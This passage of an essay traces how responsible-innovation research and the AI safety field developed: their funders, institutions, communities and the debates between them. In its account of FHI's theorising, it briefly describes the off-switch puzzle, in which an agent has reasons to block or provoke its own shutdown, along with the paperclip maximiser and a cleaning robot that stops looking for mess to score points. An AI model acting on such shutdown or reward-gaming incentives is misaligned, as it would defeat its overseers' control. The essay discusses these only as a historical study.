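A British project called SPICE showed how a funder could do this. Scientists at four universities wanted to know whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. They planned an outdoor test in which they would hang a kilometre-long hose from a balloon and pump water up it, to see whether such equipment might one day deliver the particles (SRM360, *Outdoor Experiments*).

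The water would have had no effect on the climate. But the test would have been a visible step towards a technology that many people found alarming, and its main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), put it through a "stage gate". This is a review that a project must pass before the next phase can begin. The team had to meet five criteria:

1. It had identified the risks of the test, could manage them, and they were acceptable.
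2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had a plan for explaining clearly what the project was and what it was for.
4. It had described the possible uses and effects of the technology and arranged to keep reviewing them.
5. It had found ways to learn what the public and interested groups thought.

The first two are part of any ordinary safety review. The other three concern what the test might lead to and who would have a say in it.

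An independent panel chaired by Macnaghten met in June 2011. It was satisfied on the first two criteria and asked for more work on the other three. Public consultation had already begun. The University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival* mentions a parallel study at Cardiff University that asked members of the public about the test. Nearly all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, though very few were comfortable with using particles against climate change. That September, EPSRC postponed the test to allow more consultation, while campaign groups demanded that the government cancel it.

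In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, announced that the team had called off the test. He gave two reasons, which SRM360 also records: there were no agreed international rules for such research, and two people involved had applied for a patent on related equipment before the project began. According to The Conversation, the funders knew of the possible conflict of interest before they awarded the £1.6 million grant. Scientific American's *Canceled* reports that Watson said the team learned the details only a year into the project, and that these details made him and many others deeply uncomfortable.

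Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, gave a different account. He told Physics World that EPSRC had still not given permission to proceed and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting".

The stage gate changed the research, since without it the team could have flown the balloon in 2011. But it did not produce a verdict against the test, and the accounts differ too much to show how far the review, rather than the patent, caused the cancellation. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, who wrote the 2013 framework, had all been involved in the case. Owen had advised EPSRC on the stage gate, Macnaghten had led the panel, and Stilgoe had worked with the SPICE team. They drew on the case for their framework, so it is weak independent evidence that the framework works.

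EPSRC had power over SPICE because it funded the project. "It's their money", Hunt said of the council, so the team could not spend it on something EPSRC had told them not to do. The nanotechnology centres also relied on control over funding, as did NOTA's proposal to set aside 1 per cent of technology subsidies. A research council can attach conditions to a grant, but it has no such control over a company that pays for its own experiments, as companies later did for most advanced AI.

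### Whether it becomes a formality

The European Union made responsible innovation a theme throughout Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. But Genus and Stirling argue that the programme tended to start with technologies that powerful institutions already favoured and then look for social problems those technologies might solve. When this happens, responsible innovation helps decide how to carry out a plan but not which plan to choose.

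Public engagement is open to the same objection. Its organisers decide what citizens will discuss, often after the main commitments have been made. Genus and Stirling think that advocates of responsible innovation have paid too little attention to making researchers and funders accountable, particularly to ordinary citizens. They note that advocates often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with his remedies. Following his preference for small, reversible commitments would require a funder to reconsider the technology itself, which is much more disruptive than adding a workshop to the project.

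The record since then gives this criticism some support. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, found that earlier uses of anticipatory governance on self-driving cars, solar geoengineering and carbon sequestration had been one-off public engagement exercises and had not created whole systems of governance. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked 29 European specialists in AI policy about its future. The specialists considered greater citizen participation desirable but less likely to happen than other policies.

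Miles Brundage, the student who had explained responsible innovation to the Future of Humanity Institute in 2014, applied the four dimensions to AI in a doctoral thesis that Guston supervised. The thesis, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, 2019), found efforts to govern AI weak on all four. People working in AI anticipated too little, seldom questioned their own assumptions, had a narrow idea of whom to include, and changed very little in response to others' concerns.

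Brundage also thought the framework needed adapting. The crystals in Guston and Sarewitz's example had one intended use, which a laboratory and a group of citizens could discuss. A general-purpose AI system has many uses, some of which other people will find only after its release. He therefore wanted developers to pay special attention to what they publish and to cooperate with one another. One of his examples was OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The company tried to anticipate harmful uses before deciding how much of the model to release.

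## How did AI safety form, and for whom was it written?

AI safety got most of its money from private donors until about 2023, and no parliament or research council supported it when it began. People in the field wrote mainly for one another and for those donors, and later for engineers at AI companies.

| Period | Who paid | Main readers | What counted as good work | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
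| 2000–2013 | A few private donors, and part of a large gift to Oxford | Members of mailing lists and online forums, some philosophers | A careful argument about how a very intelligent machine would behave | Institute websites, forums, philosophy papers |
| 2014–2016 | Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy | Machine-learning researchers and wealthy technologists | A distant worry restated as a problem to work on now | A bestselling book, preprints, conference workshops |
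| 2017–2022 | Open Philanthropy, AI companies and, briefly, the FTX Future Fund | Engineers at AI companies and other safety researchers | Experiments on real models | Preprints, company blogs, forums |
| 2023–2026 | Governments, AI companies and philanthropy | The same people, plus officials | Tests of new models and ways to control them | Preprints, company and government reports |

### Early warnings

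The worry that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people is older than the field of AI safety. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this in a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Five years later the British statistician I. J. Good explained how it might happen. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

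Neither man started a research programme on the problem. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes most thinking about it before 2000 as extremely speculative. By then writers such as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil were predicting a "singularity", a point after which technology would change too fast for people to follow. The astronomer Martin Rees, who was worried about humanity's survival, put both at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe".

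### The Singularity Institute and its readers

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He wanted to build an AI more intelligent than people, and to build it soon, because he expected it to do enormous good. The institute later turned to the dangers of such an AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the change to 2005, but Burden thinks the date is unclear. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. A small group of private donors, led by the investor Peter Thiel, funded the institute.

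In an early proposal about whose values a powerful AI should serve, Yudkowsky suggested that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, but only where their wishes agreed. Burden notes that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement this would take. The Danish Board of Technology's consensus conferences addressed a more modest version of the same problem.

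The institute's first readers were on mailing lists about transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Many later gathered on LessWrong, a group blog built around Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well. Its members valued calculation, long argument and a willingness to accept unwelcome conclusions, and nobody needed a degree to join. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped bring them into the field.

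### An institute at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave these ideas a base at the University of Oxford. In 2005 James Martin, who had made a fortune writing and lecturing about computers, donated more than £70 million to the university, then the largest gift in its history. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom persuaded the university to spend a small part of it on an institute for what he called "big-picture questions". Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* includes a story, which nobody can now confirm, that Bostrom won Martin over after sitting next to him at a donors' dinner.

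Bostrom had been discussing AI with Yudkowsky's circle on mailing lists for years. The two institutes mostly reasoned about an ideal agent, a machine that always picks the action with the highest expected score. In Bostrom's best-known example, someone tells such a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't help, because the machine can never be completely certain of its count, so it turns the Earth into equipment for recounting them.

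A later puzzle about an off switch shows what these researchers regarded as a result. The designers must decide how highly the machine scores being switched off. If it scores shutdown below continuing its task, it has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch, and if it scores shutdown higher, it has a reason to behave so badly that they rush to press it. Burden explains that making the machine indifferent between the two encourages it to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever things go less than very well.

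Researchers could check this argument without experiments or data about existing machines, so they could study a technology nobody had built. But their conclusions depended on whether real AI systems would resemble the ideal agent. Burden, who is sympathetic to the field, concedes that people are intelligent without maximising anything in particular. Critics also pointed out that only a minority of people at the two institutes had a background in technical AI research.

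Bostrom collected the arguments in *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and it introduced the subject to people who would not have read LessWrong.

### How a donor chose a cause

Effective altruism, the movement through which many people came to AI safety, ranks causes by how much good an extra unit of effort is likely to do. It took its name in 2011. Its early favourites included malaria nets and treatment for parasitic worms. Its careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, popularised a test with three parts, usually defined like this:

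- scale: the good done by solving one per cent of the problem;
- tractability: the percentage of the problem that a one per cent increase in resources would solve;
- neglectedness: the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources.

Multiplying the three gives the expected good per extra dollar. If the world spends $1 million a year on one problem and $1 billion on another, a further $1 million doubles spending on the first but raises spending on the second by only 0.1 per cent. If the problems are otherwise equal, the money does a thousand times as much good on the first because it is more neglected.

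AI risk scored even higher on scale. With eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of human extinction by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. Many effective altruists also count the future people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, which makes the figure far larger. A donor who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely could still conclude that work to prevent it was the best use of money.

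Tractability, one of the three terms in the calculation, is largely a guess, so the result is less precise than it looks. Campos and Schiff note that there have been no past extinctions to learn from, so funders have to rely on indirect signs of progress, and their choice of signs depends on how they expect AI to develop.

The test also steered money away from problems that already had researchers. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studies the field, said in an interview on the Overthink podcast (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*) that 80,000 Hours had argued that everybody was working on AI ethics and nobody on existential risk. She replied that AI safety has since received so much money that it no longer passes the neglectedness part of the test.

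### Money and machine-learning researchers

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI risk together in Puerto Rico. Musk gave the institute $10 million, much of which it passed on as research grants. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, soon became the main funder. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a collection of dated events and grants, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, of which $30 million was a single grant to the AI company OpenAI. Spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021.

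Because so much of the money came from one foundation, its views were very influential. Campos and Schiff describe a shift after 2015 away from the circle around MIRI and towards people who thought that AI would advance gradually and that its safety problems could be solved. They give as examples Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, and the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano.

Six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Amodei and Christiano, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for machine-learning researchers, most of whom had little interest in superintelligence. Their running example was a cleaning robot. A robot that earns points for speed may knock over a vase in its way, and one that earns points whenever it sees no mess may stop looking. Other problems were how to supervise a robot without checking everything it does, how to let it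 explore safely, and how to keep it reliable in surroundings unlike those it trained in.

A graduate student could run an experiment on any of these without having a view on existential risk. Campos and Schiff credit the paper with much of AI safety's acceptance in academic computer science. Acceptance was still partial five years later. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) records that the field had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at the big machine-learning meetings.

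### Companies founded by people who feared AI

Several of the companies that now lead AI development began partly out of concern about what AI might do. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was the first company whose declared aim was to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people in all areas. Yudkowsky introduced two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Thiel, who became its first investor. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others promised $1 billion to OpenAI, then a non-profit whose stated goal was to make sure such AI benefited everyone. Amodei and Christiano both attended its founding dinner, and each led its safety team for a time. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left to start Anthropic, whose declared purpose was safety.

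Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in this movement and now opposes it, goes further. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argued that profit explains half or less of why these companies exist. Torres attributes the rest to a belief that superintelligent AI will bring either utopia or extinction, and says almost nobody would be talking about general AI today without that belief. The personal connections support the first claim, about why the companies exist. The second, about interest in general AI, is much harder to establish, since Torres also says that Google bought DeepMind in 2014 because it hoped to make a lot of money.

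Joining an AI company made sense to people who expected someone to build powerful AI anyway. They could work on the newest models and perhaps influence how the company used them, though people disagree about whether they also sped up the technology. As a result, the industry and the people worried about it became unusually close. Campos and Schiff borrow a comparison to environmental activists who are close friends with oil executives.

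### Forums, preprints and company reviewers

Safety researchers inside and outside the companies published quickly, putting papers on arXiv, a website for work not yet peer reviewed, or on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

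David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual academic venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Researchers had to win the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, even if they worked on alignment for a living. A technology assessor who searched academic journals for the field's main arguments would have missed many of them.

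The forums provided criticism, often faster and more detailed than a journal's, but the critics tended to share the author's assumptions. Krueger thought established academics had come to dismiss LessWrong's members as overconfident beginners because of some claims popular there, such as the idea that AI systems would be "rational agents".

Company researchers' papers also had to pass review by their employers. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Another former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to publish claims about how good AI would be than about its drawbacks. Unlike the outsiders who had read drafts for the US Office of Technology Assessment, OpenAI's reviewers worked for the company whose product the papers might criticise.

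### A study of the community

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, is the closest look at how the field recruits and persuades people. The team began in 2022 by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund supported. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was then giving the field large sums through the fund. The team went on to examine online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, and Ahmed also interviewed people in the field. CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, describes a linked project in which the team studied what people working on alignment actually do.

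Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. In the typical route they describe, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. Most of the people they came across had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, and some came from physics and philosophy.

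*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for the field, draws on their account of a community that depends heavily on trust and reputation and has a large influence on policy for its size. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had also seen forum members advise one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism.

The team deliberately left other communities out of the study, so it can't show that AI safety was more closed than technology assessment, for example, which has its own small network of offices and institutes. The team started from one effective altruist's grants, which probably drew attention to the people closest to that movement, although some recipients were professors who saw the money as just another grant. The paper appeared in a special issue whose contributors, many of them critics of the AI industry,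 reviewed one another's work.

Some insiders made the same complaint, and theirs is harder to attribute to hostility. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They listed insularity and too much reliance on theoretical arguments among their field's mistakes, though the interviewer warns that the sample was not representative. Tech Policy Press, by contrast, described the community in 2024 as international and quite interdisciplinary, but it counted people who had raised similar concerns without ever calling themselves members. The wider circle had become varied by then, while the people who wrote for the forums and ran the grant programmes had much more in common with one another.

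### The field in 2026

AI safety is still a small field. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked on it full time in 2025, compared with 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on matters such as policy and advocacy. A reader pointed out that the count left out dozens of organisations, so the true number is probably higher.

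Several of the founding institutions have closed or changed their purpose. FHI shut in April 2024. MIRI gave up most of its technical research that year to work on communications and policy. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which runs to June 2026, lists 24 new organisations in 2024 and seven in 2025, many with five people or fewer. Its compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones, so the list is a poor guide to how fast the field grew. After 2023, Anthropic appears in it more often than any other organisation.

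The same collection shows government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023, including $159 million for Britain's AI safety institute. Investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups and, unlike the early donors, they expect a return. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 outside projects sharing more than $5 million from a fund that the AI companies' own association runs.

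Effective altruist donors still pay for much of the training of new researchers. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI between January 2024 and about the time of the name change. Transformer, which Open Philanthropy also funds, reported the figure. Donors close to the movement support MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

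## What happened when the two sides met?

The two fields had two well-documented encounters before AI became a mass-market product. The first was an argument about nanotechnology that began at a conference in Oxford in March 2006 and continued in journals for several years. The second was a call in April 2014 between Nick Beckstead, of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student in Arizona.

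### A forum in Oxford

Oxford's James Martin Institute hosted the conference, which was about technologies for extending life and enhancing human abilities. The institute was named after the donor whose gift had also paid for FHI. Miah's *Launch of James Martin Institute, Oxford University (2006, March)* (2009) contains rough notes from the audience.

Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing, wanted research that would delay the diseases of old age by about seven years. Aubrey de Grey wanted to repair the damage of ageing, which might let people live far longer. Kenneth Howse, who led one of the discussions, asked whether supporting Olshansky's goal committed him to supporting de Grey's as well.

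The next day a speaker identified in the notes only as "Nick", very probably FHI's director Nick Bostrom, went through ways of making people smarter, from stimulants to AI and uploading (copying a mind onto a computer). Among the questions after that session, Miah wrote down the name of Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt.

Nordmann proposed a remedy that came from technology assessment, though he was not a technology assessor himself. He later wrote a paper on the subject with Arie Rip, who had helped develop constructive technology assessment.

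### How an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), Nordmann objected to a way of arguing that he found among both admirers and critics of human enhancement. Someone begins with a technology that might be possible, stops treating it as hypothetical, and concludes that people must deal with its consequences now.

His clearest example concerns ageing. If doctors could ever stop people from ageing, refusing them the treatment might amount to murder. That is reasonable to discuss, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, which would give everybody a duty to support a project that may never work. Another of his examples concerns AI. Some futurologists argued that if machines came to act more independently, legislators would need to rewrite criminal law to hold machines responsible.

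Nordmann described several ways of making the "if" disappear, one of which is to extend a curve. In 2002, paralysed patients with electrodes could send a computer two bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at this rate they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that picking out letters by concentrating is a different achievement from transmitting a thought, so there was no single curve to extend.

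Another way is to make all technology seem alike. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had said that agriculture, plumbing and clothes were all attempts to transcend human nature. Nordmann thought that plumbing makes the world easier for people with limited bodies without changing those limits.

Nordmann was hardest on Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, who had proposed a test for people who opposed making humans more intelligent. Bostrom and Ord asked whether these people would like humans to be less intelligent. Those who said no apparently believed that the present level was the best possible, and they ought to explain why. If they couldn't, they were probably just attached to the way things are. Nordmann complained that this reversed the burden of proof. People who warned about global warming had to produce evidence, he argued, but here the people who declined to prepare for an unknown future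 had to justify themselves.

Nordmann saw the same trick in a passage by Bostrom about AI. Bostrom had written that any picture of the world in 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as treating two uncertain outcomes as equally probable, and compared it to the way creationists argue for space in the classroom. This reading goes too far, because Bostrom claimed that neither assumption was safe, which leaves the probability open. Of Nordmann's examples, this one has also held up worst, since governments now prepare for the kind of AI he called "incredible" in 2007.

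### Three objections

Nordmann's first complaint was that ethicists were too credulous. Those who debate whether everyone should have access to immortality already assume that it is coming, and so do those who denounce it. Both groups make it seem more credible, though nobody has shown that it will work.

He also thought that ethical attention was scarce. While ethicists worried about machines that could read minds, surgeons were already putting electrodes into the brains of patients with tremors or severe depression. The electrodes could change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch, and few ethicists had looked into them.

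His remaining, more philosophical objection was that people cannot judge what would be a better kind of human being, because all their standards come from the lives they lead now. Someone can easily wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould, but nobody can say whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. Enthusiasts get around this, he argued, by breaking a person down into separate functions, such as memory and lifespan, and asking for more of each. He called the resulting questions unintelligible.

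This last objection has little force against AI safety's central worry, that everyone could die, because people can understand that outcome without imagining a new kind of human being. The objection does apply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what a wiser humanity would want. If Nordmann is right, nobody could check whether the AI had correctly worked out what that humanity would want.

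The objection about credulity is stronger, but Nordmann allowed for exceptions. He praised people for responding to global warming by first asking whether the trend was real and then looking for ways to slow it, rather than writing an ethics for a flooded world. Much later AI safety research follows this pattern, especially where researchers measure what existing models can do.

### Studying the promise

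Nordmann recommended replacing speculative ethics with vision assessment, a method from technology assessment that treats making a claim about the future as an action in the present. An assessor asks how credible the claim is, whether the technology would solve a problem anyone recognises, and what the claim implies is wrong with life today.

Suppose a company announced in 2010 that it would build a machine as capable as a person. A vision assessor would ask who had made this promise before, what the company meant by "capable", and who was funding it because of the promise. The assessor could answer these questions without deciding whether the machine would arrive in 2030 or 2080. The method's weakness is that the promise's credibility is only one of several questions, and an assessor who finds the others more interesting may never examine it.

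In his paper, Nordmann also treats a future as worth discussing if people are already using it to justify research they are paying for. Human-level AI met that test no later than 2010, when DeepMind's founders set out to build it. His argument therefore gave technology assessors no reason to ignore AI after that date, though by his argument they should study the companies' plans and assumptions before the consequences. Reinhard Heil, who commented on Nordmann's paper before publication, later co-wrote the 2026 review of fears about runaway AI from the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS).

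### A reply from FHI

Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008 in the same journal, *NanoEthics*. She was then at FHI, whose director he had criticised, and the Oxford website Practical Ethics lists her as a research fellow there.

Roache addressed only the objection about scarce attention. She set the other two aside because she thought they did not make a compelling case by themselves, and she doubted that the problem of unintelligible questions existed at all. She also pointed out that Nordmann had not shown that anyone made the claim about murder in the form he gave it.

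She argued that if attention is scarce, people should direct it where it protects or produces the most value, regardless of how speculative the subject is. A remote possibility may still deserve some attention. A rule against speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance as they chose what to work on, and it would exclude some of the most important questions in ethics. She noted that under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people should prepare for a very unlikely event if the harm would be severe enough.

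This is close to the reasoning that later led effective altruists to spend money on AI risk, and it is a good answer to the claim that ethicists should stick to what is likely. But a cost-benefit analysis requires a probability, and Nordmann's objection about credulity was that enthusiasts were making remote technologies look closer than they were. Roache set that objection aside, although it is the part of his case that most weakens hers.

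In 2003, three researchers in Toronto warned that ethics was lagging behind nanotechnology. By 2009, the ethics of nanotechnology had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip reviewed the subject that year in *Mind the gap revisited*, published in *Nature Nanotechnology*. They thought much of this work looked too far ahead, discussing devices that read thoughts and neglecting devices that let a hospital monitor patients at home.

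Nordmann and Rip suggested that this was because funders wanted ethics, and because a philosopher who discusses the dangers of a technology also advertises its power. The most visionary promoters were therefore the first to call for ethical debate, and nobody had much incentive to check the promises or hold people to them later. Nordmann and Rip wanted ethicists to discuss the "quality of promises" and to separate what the laws of physics permit from what engineers can build. They also worried that alarm about distant visions might discredit harmless work in the same laboratories.

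In a 2007 collection on nanoethics, the editors had suggested that it was better to raise irrelevant concerns than to be caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this overlooked the opportunity cost, because ethicists could be working on something else. They said there were good reasons to think this cost was too high and gave examples of neglected problems, but neither they nor Roache estimated it.

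### Positions in between

Armin Grunwald, the head of ITAS, had helped to develop vision assessment, and he thought both sides were partly right. He held that ethics depends on assumptions about the future, and he was willing to let philosophers explore remote technologies if they first examined the basis for those assumptions. He preferred to call the result "explorative philosophy" because he did not think it could tell people what to do in the way applied ethics is supposed to. Under his rule, a philosopher in 2007 could have written about superintelligent machines but could not have used the argument alone to demand a new law.

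Others looked for a compromise. Philip Brey wrote in 2012 that ethicists had to avoid both idle speculation and starting their work too late, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, drew on the history of environmental ethics to defend speculation about computing. She argued that speculation can bring out values people might otherwise overlook and raise questions nobody would have asked.

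Bostrom agreed with his critics about prediction more than the quarrel suggests. In *Technological revolutions* (2007), he gave several reasons why it is hard to judge a technological revolution at its start. People cannot predict its long-term effects, their own choices help bring those effects about, and the revolution may change the culture, or even the human nature, of the people who live with it. Nordmann started from much the same difficulties and concluded that ethicists should work from the present, but Bostrom wanted to assess technological revolutions anyway because he thought they were among the most important things that happen to humanity.

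The essay is also relevant to the plan to check the quality of promises. Bostrom accepted that a speaker's funding, career incentives and ideology are useful evidence about whether to believe them. But he defended the custom of leaving such things out of academic arguments, because raising them tends to start feuds. A vision assessor has to ask about them, and the people who hold the vision may well be insulted.

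Another of his essays, *Technological revolutions and the problem of prediction*, appeared in the 2007 collection whose editors Nordmann and Rip were answering, so the two sides were reading each other by then, at least on nanotechnology.

The argument has continued. Nordmann later also criticized anticipatory governance, saying that talk about the future can give people an illusion of control over it. *From Nano to Quantum* (2025) extends the dispute to quantum technology, and *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) proposes choosing an ethical method based on a technology's maturity.

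### The dispute in numbers

Roache and her critics both appealed to a comparison that nobody had worked out. Invented figures show what it depends on.

Suppose a foundation can pay one team to work for a year on one of two problems. The first is a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, with estimates of its probability ranging from one in a thousand to one in a million. The second is a medical implant fault with a 90 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people. A year's work on either problem would reduce its expected deaths by one per cent.

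The expected loss from a harm is its size multiplied by its probability. For the implant, that is 0.9 × 10,000, or 9,000 deaths, so the team would save 90 lives on average. For the catastrophe, a probability of one in a thousand gives a million expected deaths, and the team would save 10,000 lives. A probability of one in a million gives 1,000 expected deaths, and the team would save ten lives.

The foundation should fund work on the catastrophe if its probability is above nine in a million, or about one in 111,000, and work on the implant if it is lower. Estimates range from well below that threshold to well above it, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely.

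The foundation could average the estimates instead. If it thinks the highest and lowest are equally likely to be right, the average is about one in 2,000, and work on the catastrophe saves over fifty times as many lives as the implant. The implant saves more lives only if the foundation gives the higher figure less than about one chance in 125 of being right. The most alarming estimate therefore largely determines the average. Nordmann's complaint about credulity matters most here, because the foundation has to decide whether that estimate deserves even one chance in 125.

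The result also depends on how much the work helps. If the team understood the catastrophe so poorly that a year's effort reduced the expected deaths by only 0.01 per cent, the break-even point would be nine in ten thousand, and the implant would be the better choice across nearly the whole range.

Many people in responsible innovation would have objected to relying on a single estimate at all. They preferred robust measures, meaning ones that work tolerably well in many different futures. Suppose the foundation could instead build a general system for reporting faults and stopping dangerous work, and that this would reduce the expected deaths from both problems by 0.6 per cent.

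| What the team works on | Lives saved if the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance | Lives saved if it has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe | 10,000 | 10 |
| The implant | 90 | 90 |
| The general system | 6,054 | 60 |

If the foundation wants at least half of the best possible result in each case, only the general system will do. But another common test of robustness is to minimise the worst regret, the number of lives lost by not having made the best choice. The worst regret is 80 lives for the catastrophe, 3,946 for the general system and 9,910 for the implant, so working on the catastrophe does best on this test.

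The preference for general institutions also depends on whether institutions built for ordinary hazards would cope with an extreme one. If the general system reduced the expected deaths from the catastrophe by only 0.1 per cent, it would save 1,054 lives in the first column and fail the first test as well.

### The call of April 2014

By the time Beckstead called Brundage, the argument over nanotechnology had become a familiar story in responsible innovation. Eric Drexler had predicted machines that would build things atom by atom, and the chemist Richard Smalley had disputed that they were possible. According to Beckstead's notes, many people in Brundage's field saw that episode as a warning against concentrating on the distant future, though people in the field disagreed about how far ahead to look. Beckstead mentioned Nordmann's paper in connection with the warning.

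Beckstead had sent his questions in advance. He asked how much researchers in these fields cared about catastrophic risks from AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and whose work FHI could learn the most from.

The two groups developed apart partly because they studied different things. Researchers at FHI might ask how an advanced AI could escape control. Brundage's colleagues were more interested in the system that produces technologies, so they might ask who decides which AI research gets funded.

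Brundage attributed his field's shorter time horizon partly to doubts about whether anyone can think usefully about the distant future. A poor forecasting record is a good reason to distrust a predicted date, but a weaker reason to expect that nothing drastic will happen, because that is also a forecast.

The difference between median and worst cases was more serious. In the example above, an assessor who considered only the median case would miss the catastrophe, because even the highest estimate puts its probability at 1 in 1,000. An FHI researcher who considered only the worst case would miss the faulty implant.

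Brundage could only guess how many of his colleagues had heard of FHI. He thought their lack of interest in catastrophic AI might come partly from not knowing FHI's arguments and partly from generalising from earlier fears and failed predictions. If he was right, reading the arguments might have changed some minds, but colleagues who distrusted such predictions had a reason not to read them.

He did think science and technology studies could give FHI a better sense of which developments are inevitable and which depend on people's choices. FHI could also draw on technology assessors' decades of work on methods for judging the risks of future technologies, and on the literature about "dual-use" technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. He recommended ITAS and suggested people to contact, including David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, whose joint work had launched real-time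 technology assessment, and the British researchers who developed the responsible innovation framework.

Brundage acknowledged that his field had influenced the 2003 nanotechnology law but had otherwise not had much success in changing American policy. He thought the BRAIN Initiative, the US government's new brain research programme, had professed concern for ethics but done little about it. He also knew of no framework that could handle a technology that might let a very small, unorganised group threaten human survival. He thought general frameworks might still reduce catastrophic risks, but might not be enough in the longer term.

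That last reservation is about the same weakness that appeared in the worked example. Neither man could say how well institutions designed for ordinary technologies would handle an extreme danger, and they ended the call without a joint plan to find out.

### Brundage's attempts to join the fields

Brundage had begun trying to connect the two sides before the call. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* for a September 2013 conference in Oxford, addressing AI researchers, who often said that socially responsible research was important. He told them that work on the effects of AI usually covered one application at a time, which was little help to anyone working on a different one. He wanted them to draw on responsible innovation and make questions about AI's effects part of research across the whole field.

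The chapter came out in 2016, alongside a survey of when experts expected human-level AI. Other publications have cited it 59 times, according to Altmetric. That is respectable for a conference chapter but few for a proposal meant to change how a whole discipline works. The paper that set out the four dimensions of responsible innovation had more than 500 citations by 2019.

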